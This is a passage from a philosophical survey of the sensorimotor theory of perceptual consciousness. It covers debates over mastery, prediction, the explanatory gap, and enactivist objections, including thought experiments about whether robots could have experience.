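Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar give a partial answer on illusions in *Perceptual presence enacted*. An animal that takes a reflection in a pond for a fly is attuned to a fly when no fly is there. It finds this out when it tries to catch the fly and the encounter goes differently from earlier encounters with flies. So attunement can fit or fail to fit the situation without being true or false. This works for errors that the animal can discover by acting. It is less clear what makes an experience mistaken when the animal never acts on it, although Myin and colleagues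 could appeal to what would happen if it did.

### O'Regan's side of the argument

The theory looks most like the kind Hutto opposes in O'Regan and Noë's 2001 reply to commentators. To show that they weren't behaviourists, they wrote that their theory "takes as primitive" the idea that perceivers have knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies. They added that the brain must sort these contingencies into categories such as red and blue, and then use the fact that the contingencies currently hold. They compared this to concept manipulation in an expert system, a computer program that typically reasons from stored rules, which is an odd model for a skill like tying shoelaces.

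However, the comparison concerns categories and conscious awareness, not the lower layer of mastery. They clearly didn't think that mastery was just stored information, since in the same reply they denied that programming sensorimotor contingencies into a laptop would give it the relevant knowledge. They argued that a machine without a body could hardly be familiar with the effects of moving one.

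O'Regan's later work puts more emphasis on ability. Myin and Hutto note in *Enacting is Enough* that a 2009 chapter by Myin and O'Regan makes only very weak claims about knowledge. Degenaar and O'Regan later described their theory as stressing perceptual capacities. But O'Regan and Degenaar still use the older wording in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, where they write that a perceiver "knows implicitly that" an action would produce a certain sensory change.

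Silverman, who worked in the same Paris laboratory as O'Regan, gives the clearest account of mastery as ability. He defines it as the ability to act in a way that is sensitive to the sensorimotor contingencies that currently hold. Many other abilities, such as catching a ball, depend on this one, so it can ground a person's dispositions and still be an ability. This answers Hutto and Myin's objection to Noë's remark.

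It also helps explain how a perceiver can exercise mastery while doing nothing. Silverman imagines two missiles flying straight at an aeroplane, one with working guidance and one that would hold its course whatever its sensor detected. They move in the same way, but only the first is using its sensitivity to the target, because it would turn if the aeroplane drifted off centre. Likewise, someone who merely looks at a tomato may be drawing on an ability that they would display if they reached for it.

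Silverman would keep the word "knowledge" for adults and others who can think about what they perceive, and use "attunement" for infants, animals and machines. If O'Regan accepts this, he differs from Hutto and Myin on basic perception mainly in vocabulary.

### Prediction or dynamics?

This leaves open what goes on in a perceiver who has mastery. The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed in 2014 that the brain contains a model that predicts how sensory input would change with various movements. Seth used this to explain synaesthesia, in which some people experience colours when they see letters or words. These colours don't seem to belong to the outside world, and Seth suggests this is because the brain predicts too few ways they would change with movement. Clark had already connected the sensorimotor theory with predictive models in 2012.

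Prediction gives mastery a definite function, and researchers can build and test predictive models. But the usual predictive account also treats mastery as an inner representation. In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, another review of the book, Froese (2014) takes how easily Seth and Clark absorbed the theory as a sign that it had never fully broken with the traditional view. Myin and colleagues reply to Seth that sensitivity to a pattern doesn't require a model of it, just as the planets follow Newton's laws without containing a description of them.

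O'Regan and Degenaar also doubt that the brain predicts each possible change, since there are probably infinitely many. Their example is colour. Let *u* stand for the responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor to the light falling on a surface, and *v* for their responses to the light it reflects. To a good approximation, *v* = *Au*, where *A* is a table of nine numbers that depends on the surface's colour. When someone carries a red object from a white room into a blue one, *u* and *v* change but *A* stays the same, so the brain only has to check whether the relation for red holds.

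They answer the objection that the brain must then store *A* by saying that the brain needs processes that enable the interaction *A* describes, but that these processes don't themselves describe *A*. They also suggest a possible link with predictive theories in which the brain predicts its own higher-level activity rather than the exact sensory input. So O'Regan's version doesn't rule out prediction, as long as experience isn't identified with the predictions.

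The alternative is to describe mastery as a pattern in how brain, body and environment affect one another over time. In 2013 Thomas Buhrmann, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Xabier Barandiaran used the mathematics of dynamical systems to distinguish several meanings of "sensorimotor contingency". One is the full set of sensory changes an agent's movements could produce in a given environment. Another is the narrower set of paths the agent follows when its sensations also steer its movements. Others concern which of these patterns help the agent do something, and how well they serve its aims. These distinctions address Hutto's question about the missile by separating what a system does from the standard by which it succeeds or fails.

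A dynamical account also has to explain how movements that a perceiver could make, but doesn't, can matter to their present experience. Silverman reports an answer from Martin Flament-Fultot, who compares the perceiver to a coiled spring. A spring's present stiffness determines how it would behave if someone pressed it, although nothing in the spring represents being pressed. A perceiver's present state could likewise determine how they would respond to the far side of a tomato. The comparison shows that mastery needn't be a representation, but it doesn't show that human mastery works this way or explain why a perceiver sees and a spring doesn't.

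### Does dropping knowledge answer the causal objection?

Loughlin argues that Hutto and Myin's version has a further advantage, because it can answer the objection that movement merely causes experience. He thinks the appeal to knowledge leaves O'Regan and Noë with a dilemma. If perceivers must be moving now, the theory is false, as he illustrates with a 74-year-old woman who felt the incision and heard the surgeon speak while drugs paralysed her during surgery. If perceivers need only knowledge gained from earlier movement, a critic can say that the movement trained the brain, which now produces the experience by itself.

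Loughlin's solution is to drop the claim that perceivers need knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies. Facts about a perceiver's body and its engagement with the world then determine both how an experience comes about and what it is, so critics can no longer treat these as separate questions. Critics who say the brain has a special role because it processes content must also solve the Hard Problem of Content.

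This doesn't defeat the objection. An oven's temperature determines what a loaf's crust is like without being part of the crust, and facts about the body could likewise determine an experience without being part of it. A critic also doesn't have to appeal to content, and could instead hold that experience depends on a particular kind of physical activity in the brain, a possibility that Loughlin sets aside for lack of evidence.

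Paralysis also remains a problem. Loughlin says that a paralysed person's experience differs from other people's to the extent that their embodiment differs, which suggests a larger difference than we find in Prinz's examples of patients who can't move but still see. Myin and Degenaar explain these cases better by saying that past interactions have left such people attuned. But this attunement is a lasting change in the person, presumably much of it in the brain, so a critic can again say that past movement produced the attunement and that the brain now produces the experience.

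## Does the theory explain why anything is felt at all?

O'Regan and Noë had accused brain-based theories of hiding the problem of consciousness at a deeper level instead of solving it, and many readers thought their own appeal to skilled movement did the same. In their reply to the commentaries on their 2001 article, they listed eleven that expressed doubt that they had closed the explanatory gap, and they counted the journal's editor among the doubters.

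In *Seeing, acting, and knowing*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (2001) argues that whenever someone claims that visual experience consists of X, we can ask why X should lead to that experience, or to any experience at all. O'Regan and Noë ask this about brain processes, and Pylyshyn asks it about their own proposal, the use of sensorimotor contingencies. He adds that blind people can become very good at recognising objects without having visual experiences. This example is weaker than his general objection, because touch obeys different sensorimotor laws from sight.

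The psychologist Klaus Oberauer (2001), in *The explanatory gap is still there*, applies the complaint to colour. On O'Regan and Noë's account, seeing red involves knowing how incoming information would change with movement. Oberauer asks whether the perceiver experiences this information. If so, he argues, they have explained one experience by another. If not, they must explain why registering changes that nobody experiences should feel like anything, and why like red rather than green. O'Regan and Noë had argued that the experience of red has no simple core, but Oberauer replies that this only makes its felt quality complex.

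Oberauer also argues that if sensorimotor contingencies explain experience, its existence should follow logically from them. If we built them into a robot that drives a Porsche, we should be able to deduce that the robot has a rich inner life. Oberauer would rather stay agnostic, "even for a very graceful robot". Many philosophers think this standard is too strict, since science might discover that experience is a certain physical process without anyone being able to deduce it. But O'Regan and Noë can't easily make this reply, given their own argument against rhythmic firing.

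### The ping-pong robot

Clark and Toribio make the same point with a ping-pong-playing robot, a simple version of which already existed. The robot uses visual input, learns its own sensorimotor contingencies and uses them to pursue simple goals, such as winning by only a few points. Clark and Toribio say that it meets all the conditions O'Regan and Noë set, yet they find it implausible that it has even a modest visual experience. They suggest that the theory might explain how visual experiences get their contents but not why such experiences occur at all.

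The ping-pong robot seems to have both layers of O'Regan's account, because it has mastery and uses it in planning. Degenaar and O'Regan offer a way to exclude it. They agree that adding speech or planning to a machine doesn't make it conscious while its abilities remain very restricted. They compare consciousness to intelligence, which a machine lacks if it can do only one thing but may have if it flexibly uses many abilities, without any special "intelligence-capacity". This is a reasonable answer about the ping-pong robot, but they don't say how many abilities would be enough, and Clark and Toribio could ask the same question about a more versatile machine.

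### Would people stop believing in qualia?

In the 2001 article, O'Regan and Noë tried to remove part of the problem by attributing people's belief in qualia, the felt qualities of experience, to two errors. First, people overlook how complicated an experience is, so it seems to contain a single, unified sensation. Second, they mistake easy access to the details of a scene for having all of them in consciousness at once.

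The philosopher Jonathan Cohen (2001) argues in *Whither visual representations? Whither qualia?* that if these errors produce the belief, correcting them should make it disappear. But someone could learn all about eye movements and the uneven retina, and accept that they don't represent the whole scene at once, and still think that looking at it feels like something. Cohen concludes that the belief must have another source, though he notes that experiments could presumably settle the matter.

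Cohen's point is about belief, so O'Regan and Noë would need to explain why people still believe in qualia when the supposed causes of that belief are gone. They could compare qualia to a visual illusion that persists after people learn the truth. However, people who measure two lines and find them equal usually stop believing that the lines differ, even if the lines still look different.

### Three questions and two properties

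In their reply to the commentators, they change approach and say they close the gap by explaining why sensations have a feel, rather than by dismissing qualia. They separate three questions: why something looks one way rather than another, why one experience is visual and another tactile, and why there is any experience at all.

The theory is most useful for explaining why experiences differ. As a person walks around a cube, its outline changes in a way that a sphere's does not, and O'Regan and Noë say that knowing this is at least part of what it is for something to look cubical. The argument is most persuasive for softness, an example used in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness* (O'Regan, Myin and Noë, 2005). We can imagine any brain process going with a feeling of hardness, but it is much more difficult to imagine squeezing a sponge, feeling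 it give way and experiencing it as hard. However, "soft" partly means that something gives way, whereas "red" doesn't obviously mean anything about movement, so Oberauer's question about red and green remains.

O'Regan and Noë add bodiliness and grabbiness to explain why there is any experience at all. Bodiliness is the extent to which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. Grabbiness is the extent to which sudden changes in the input seize attention. The input from a book in front of someone changes with every blink and turn of the head, and if the book moves, the person notices at once. Neither is true of a book that the person only knows is in the next room.

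With these two properties, O'Regan and his co-authors try to explain four features of experience, which Myin and O'Regan set out in 2002:

- *Forcible presence* is the way a sensation imposes itself without any mental effort. A book is present in this way because the slightest movement of the body changes the input from it, and any movement of the book draws attention.
- *Ongoingness* is the impression that something is happening in us now, like the humming of a motor. They say it consists in understanding that bodiliness and grabbiness currently hold, so nothing in the brain has to hum along with it.
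- *Ineffability* means that there is always more to an experience than we can put into words. The same is true of practical skills.
- *Subjectivity* means that an experience is someone's own and is *for* that person. They explain this by saying that a perceiver devotes all her capacities to whatever she is conscious of.

The 2005 paper, which renames the two properties "corporality" and "alerting capacity", also plots various mental states by how much of each they have.

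| State | Bodiliness | Grabbiness | Sensory feel, according to O'Regan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing, hearing, touching, smelling | High | High | Full |
| Pain | Lower | Very high | Full |
| Sense of where one's limbs are | High | None | None |
| Feeling rich | Slight | Little | Slight |
| Thinking and remembering | None | None | None |

The plot makes the proposal more precise, since both properties are measurable. But headaches raise a difficulty. A headache has low bodiliness, because it changes little whatever the sufferer does, yet it has plenty of sensory feel. O'Regan and colleagues suggest that this low bodiliness may explain why headaches seem to be inside us. If so, bodiliness affects where a sensation seems to be, but it is less clear that bodiliness makes the sensation felt.

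The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie raised another difficulty in *Sins of omission and commission* (2001), objecting that dreamers have visual experiences while their eyes aren't interacting with the world. The 2005 answer is that dreamers implicitly and wrongly assume that moving would change their input and that a sudden event would catch their attention. This fits a theory about possible movements, and it means the brain doesn't have to recreate every detail of a scene. But it also means that a state of the sleeping brain can be enough for a vivid experience at that moment. A critic can then ask why that state should feel like anything, which is the question O'Regan and Noë asked about rhythmic firing.

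### If that is all experience is

Bodiliness and grabbiness are meant to distinguish sensations from thoughts. But thoughts can be conscious too, so O'Regan and colleagues say that their plot measures sensory quality and not consciousness itself. To explain consciousness they add cognitive access, the upper layer of O'Regan's account. They then argue in three steps:

1. Scientists can study sensorimotor skills, including their bodiliness and grabbiness.
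2. Scientists can study cognitive access.
3. *If* having a conscious experience amounts to having cognitive access to the exercise of such skills, scientists can study felt experience too.

The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on the "if" clause, which Clark, Toribio and Oberauer doubt. O'Regan and colleagues partly recognise this, writing that someone who doesn't accept the sensorimotor approach could say that bodiliness and grabbiness describe sensations but explain nothing.

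The ping-pong robot's camera input already changes when it moves. Suppose engineers also made any sudden event interrupt its planning. The robot would then have bodiliness, grabbiness and a form of access. Someone who doubted that the original robot felt anything would have little reason to think the modified one did, unless they already accepted that experience consists of these features.

O'Regan and colleagues defend their theory by comparing consciousness to life. Early in the twentieth century, they say, people thought that an unexplained vital essence caused cell division, metabolism and respiration. Biologists now hold that such processes are what life is, so they no longer look for an essence that causes them. O'Regan and colleagues suggest that we could likewise stop looking for something that generates sensation.

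David Chalmers had already answered this kind of comparison between consciousness and life in 1995. People who believed in a vital essence doubted that physical mechanisms could do what living bodies do, and biologists showed that they could. But with consciousness, he argued, we can explain everything a perceiver does and still ask why perceiving feels like something. O'Regan would reply that this further question only seems to make sense, as the question about life once did. The analogy shows that such a change of view is possible, but not that it would be right for consciousness.

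Hutto thinks the explanatory gap can reappear between descriptions. Even if experiencing red is a kind of activity, describing the activity doesn't seem to tell us what the experience is like. He and Myin later proposed rejecting the problem instead of solving it. If experiencing simply is a way of engaging with the world, there aren't two things whose connection needs explaining.

This position is more modest than O'Regan's because it doesn't claim to explain how feeling arises. But it gives up an advantage that O'Regan and Noë said their theory had over brain-based theories. A neuroscientist could also say that experience is a certain pattern of neural firing and decline to explain how feeling arises. The choice would then depend on which identity claim better explains how experiences differ, and the sensorimotor theory has a stronger case there.

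### Is a living subject missing?

Autopoietic enactivists hold that experience depends on the self-maintaining organisation of living things. They share O'Regan's emphasis on action but think he leaves out the subject who acts. In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (2005), the philosopher Evan Thompson accepts that sensorimotor patterns help to explain why seeing differs from hearing. He points out that Noë himself, writing with Susan Hurley in 2003, claimed to explain only such differences and assumed that perceivers have experiences. Thompson thinks the more ambitious account, which O'Regan shares, needs two additions.

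One objection is that the theory needs an account of the self, because mastery is a kind of knowledge and knowledge needs a knower. Thompson compares the guided missile in O'Regan and Noë's example with bacteria that tumble about until they happen to face more sugar and then swim towards it. Both adjust their movements to what they sense. But a bacterium continually produces and maintains itself, and sugar counts as food only because of what the bacterium needs to stay alive. Nothing matters to the missile in this way, so Thompson says that its mastery is only something an observer attributes to it.

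The other addition is the sense that an experience is one's own. A person who picks up a bottle attends to the bottle, but also feels the grasping as theirs, without having to identify it as theirs. Thompson argues that Myin and O'Regan explain how an object becomes available to a subject, but not how the subject's experience of it feels like their own. The other features Myin and O'Regan describe also depend on this sense, since they define ongoingness as something happening "to me" and forcible presence as something imposing itself "upon me".

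Thompson also objects that O'Regan and Noë tie consciousness too closely to attention. They say someone absorbed in conversation doesn't hear a drill outside until they notice it. Thompson thinks the person hears it in the background all along, and that the noise must already be affecting them to attract their attention.

In *How enactive is the dynamic sensorimotor account of raw feel?*, Scarinzi (2014) makes a similar complaint about O'Regan's later work, arguing that his approach neglects the subjectivity of experience and the role of the emotionally aroused body.

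The four features don't clearly capture what these objections describe. But Pylyshyn's question also applies to an appeal to life, because we can still ask why a system that maintains itself should feel anything. Thompson tries to narrow the gap by placing it between the body as we experience it and the body as a living organism, rather than between mind and matter. The two sides then have something in common, but a bacterium also maintains itself, and that gives us no obvious reason to think it feels anything.

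### Zombies and the living dead

Degenaar and O'Regan reply that life may be needed to develop perceptual abilities without being part of what perceptual experience is. They take their own view as the default, because it appeals to fewer things, and ask what autopoietic enactivists can add. They see no reason to think that experiencing the world requires experiencing one's own body, since they want to explain the experience of colour, not the experience of being its subject. They also cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's "swampman", an exact copy of a person created by accident. They argue that its experiences would be no less vivid if it had appeared a minute ago, so a perceiver need not have made itself what it is. This is a fair point about a perceiver's history, but swampman would still breathe and digest, so the example doesn't show that experience is possible without life.

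Degenaar and O'Regan then compare two imaginary systems. One is alive but can do little more than guide a missile, and it gets nutrients only when it guides the missile well. The other is a robot that walks, talks, responds to people's moods and writes papers on the mystery of its own consciousness, but runs on batteries and eventually wears out because it can't renew itself. They say that on their view the robot has experience and the living system doesn't, while autopoietic enactivists must say the opposite.

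They are only half right about their opponents. They define autopoietic enactivists as holding that life is *necessary* for experience. Such enactivists must deny that the robot is conscious, but they need not claim that the living missile is, because they can say the missile lacks something else that experience requires.

The robot is therefore the important case, and Degenaar and O'Regan use it to define two kinds of creature. Both can sense and do everything that we can, but *zombies* have no experience, while the *living dead* lack the self-producing organisation of living things. (Chalmers's better-known zombies are also physical duplicates of us.) Degenaar and O'Regan regard zombies as nonsensical, but think that whether the living dead are possible is an open, empirical question. Autopoietic enactivists would have to say that the living dead feel nothing, so if they accept that the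 living dead are possible, they must accept that zombies are too.

This argument also gives O'Regan a reason for the assumption on which his explanation depends. Degenaar and O'Regan argue that we learn to talk about perceptual experience from what people do and say, not by finding out about their metabolism. If autopoietic enactivists are right, we would need to check whether the talking robot has a metabolism before deciding whether it sees. Following Wittgenstein, Degenaar and O'Regan suspect that a notion of experience unconnected to anything a creature does has no real use. They admit that this is controversial, and philosophers who take the hard problem seriously will deny that how we learn a word determines what it refers to.

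The philosopher Thomas Netland (2022) considers that objection in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception*. We may learn the name "Venus" from a bright point in the night sky without learning that Venus is a planet. He nevertheless accepts that perception is different, because if we look for it behind what perceivers do, we may forget what we meant by the word. He therefore argues with Degenaar and O'Regan from their own premises.

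Netland says that they have misunderstood their opponents, who require *adaptive autonomy*, not metabolism. A system has adaptive autonomy if it consists of processes that keep one another going and would otherwise break down, and if it adjusts its behaviour to prevent this. Habits can form such a system, just as cells can. For example, lighting a cigarette doesn't help a smoker survive, but it helps to maintain a way of life.

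Netland also thinks that perceptual behaviour shows that things matter to the perceiver, not just that the perceiver has sensorimotor abilities. Degenaar and O'Regan had suggested that seeing a friend's sadness might partly consist in a tendency to comfort her. Netland replies that this doesn't explain why seeing her sad moves someone to comfort her.

### What would a robot need?

Neither O'Regan nor Thompson thinks that a simple guidance system feels anything, but they disagree about what a robot would need in order to feel. O'Regan thinks it would need a wide range of perceptual abilities and the ability to use them in thought, speech and action. In his view, it would have to be alive only if engineers couldn't produce those abilities otherwise. Thompson thinks a robot would first have to be a self, with an organisation that it produces and maintains. He doesn't restrict such organisation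 to the chemistry of cells, so this requirement needn't rule out every machine.

Netland is closer to O'Regan than he first appears. He says that a machine designed to imitate a perceiver doesn't perceive just by doing so, because its existence doesn't depend on what it does. But he says that if a machine behaved like a perceiver consistently and for long enough, we would need very good reasons to deny that it perceives. He adds that such a machine would meet the behavioural criteria for adaptive autonomy.

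The two positions could still differ on the battery-powered robot, which might act as though it cared about its friends and its future while doing nothing to keep itself running. If behaviour is what counts, Netland should accept that the robot perceives, as O'Regan does. But if its existence must really be at stake, Netland has to look beyond its behaviour at how it is organised, a step Degenaar and O'Regan object to. Oberauer could remain agnostic in either case, since he cannot deduce that the robot feels anything from a wide range of abilities or a precarious existence.
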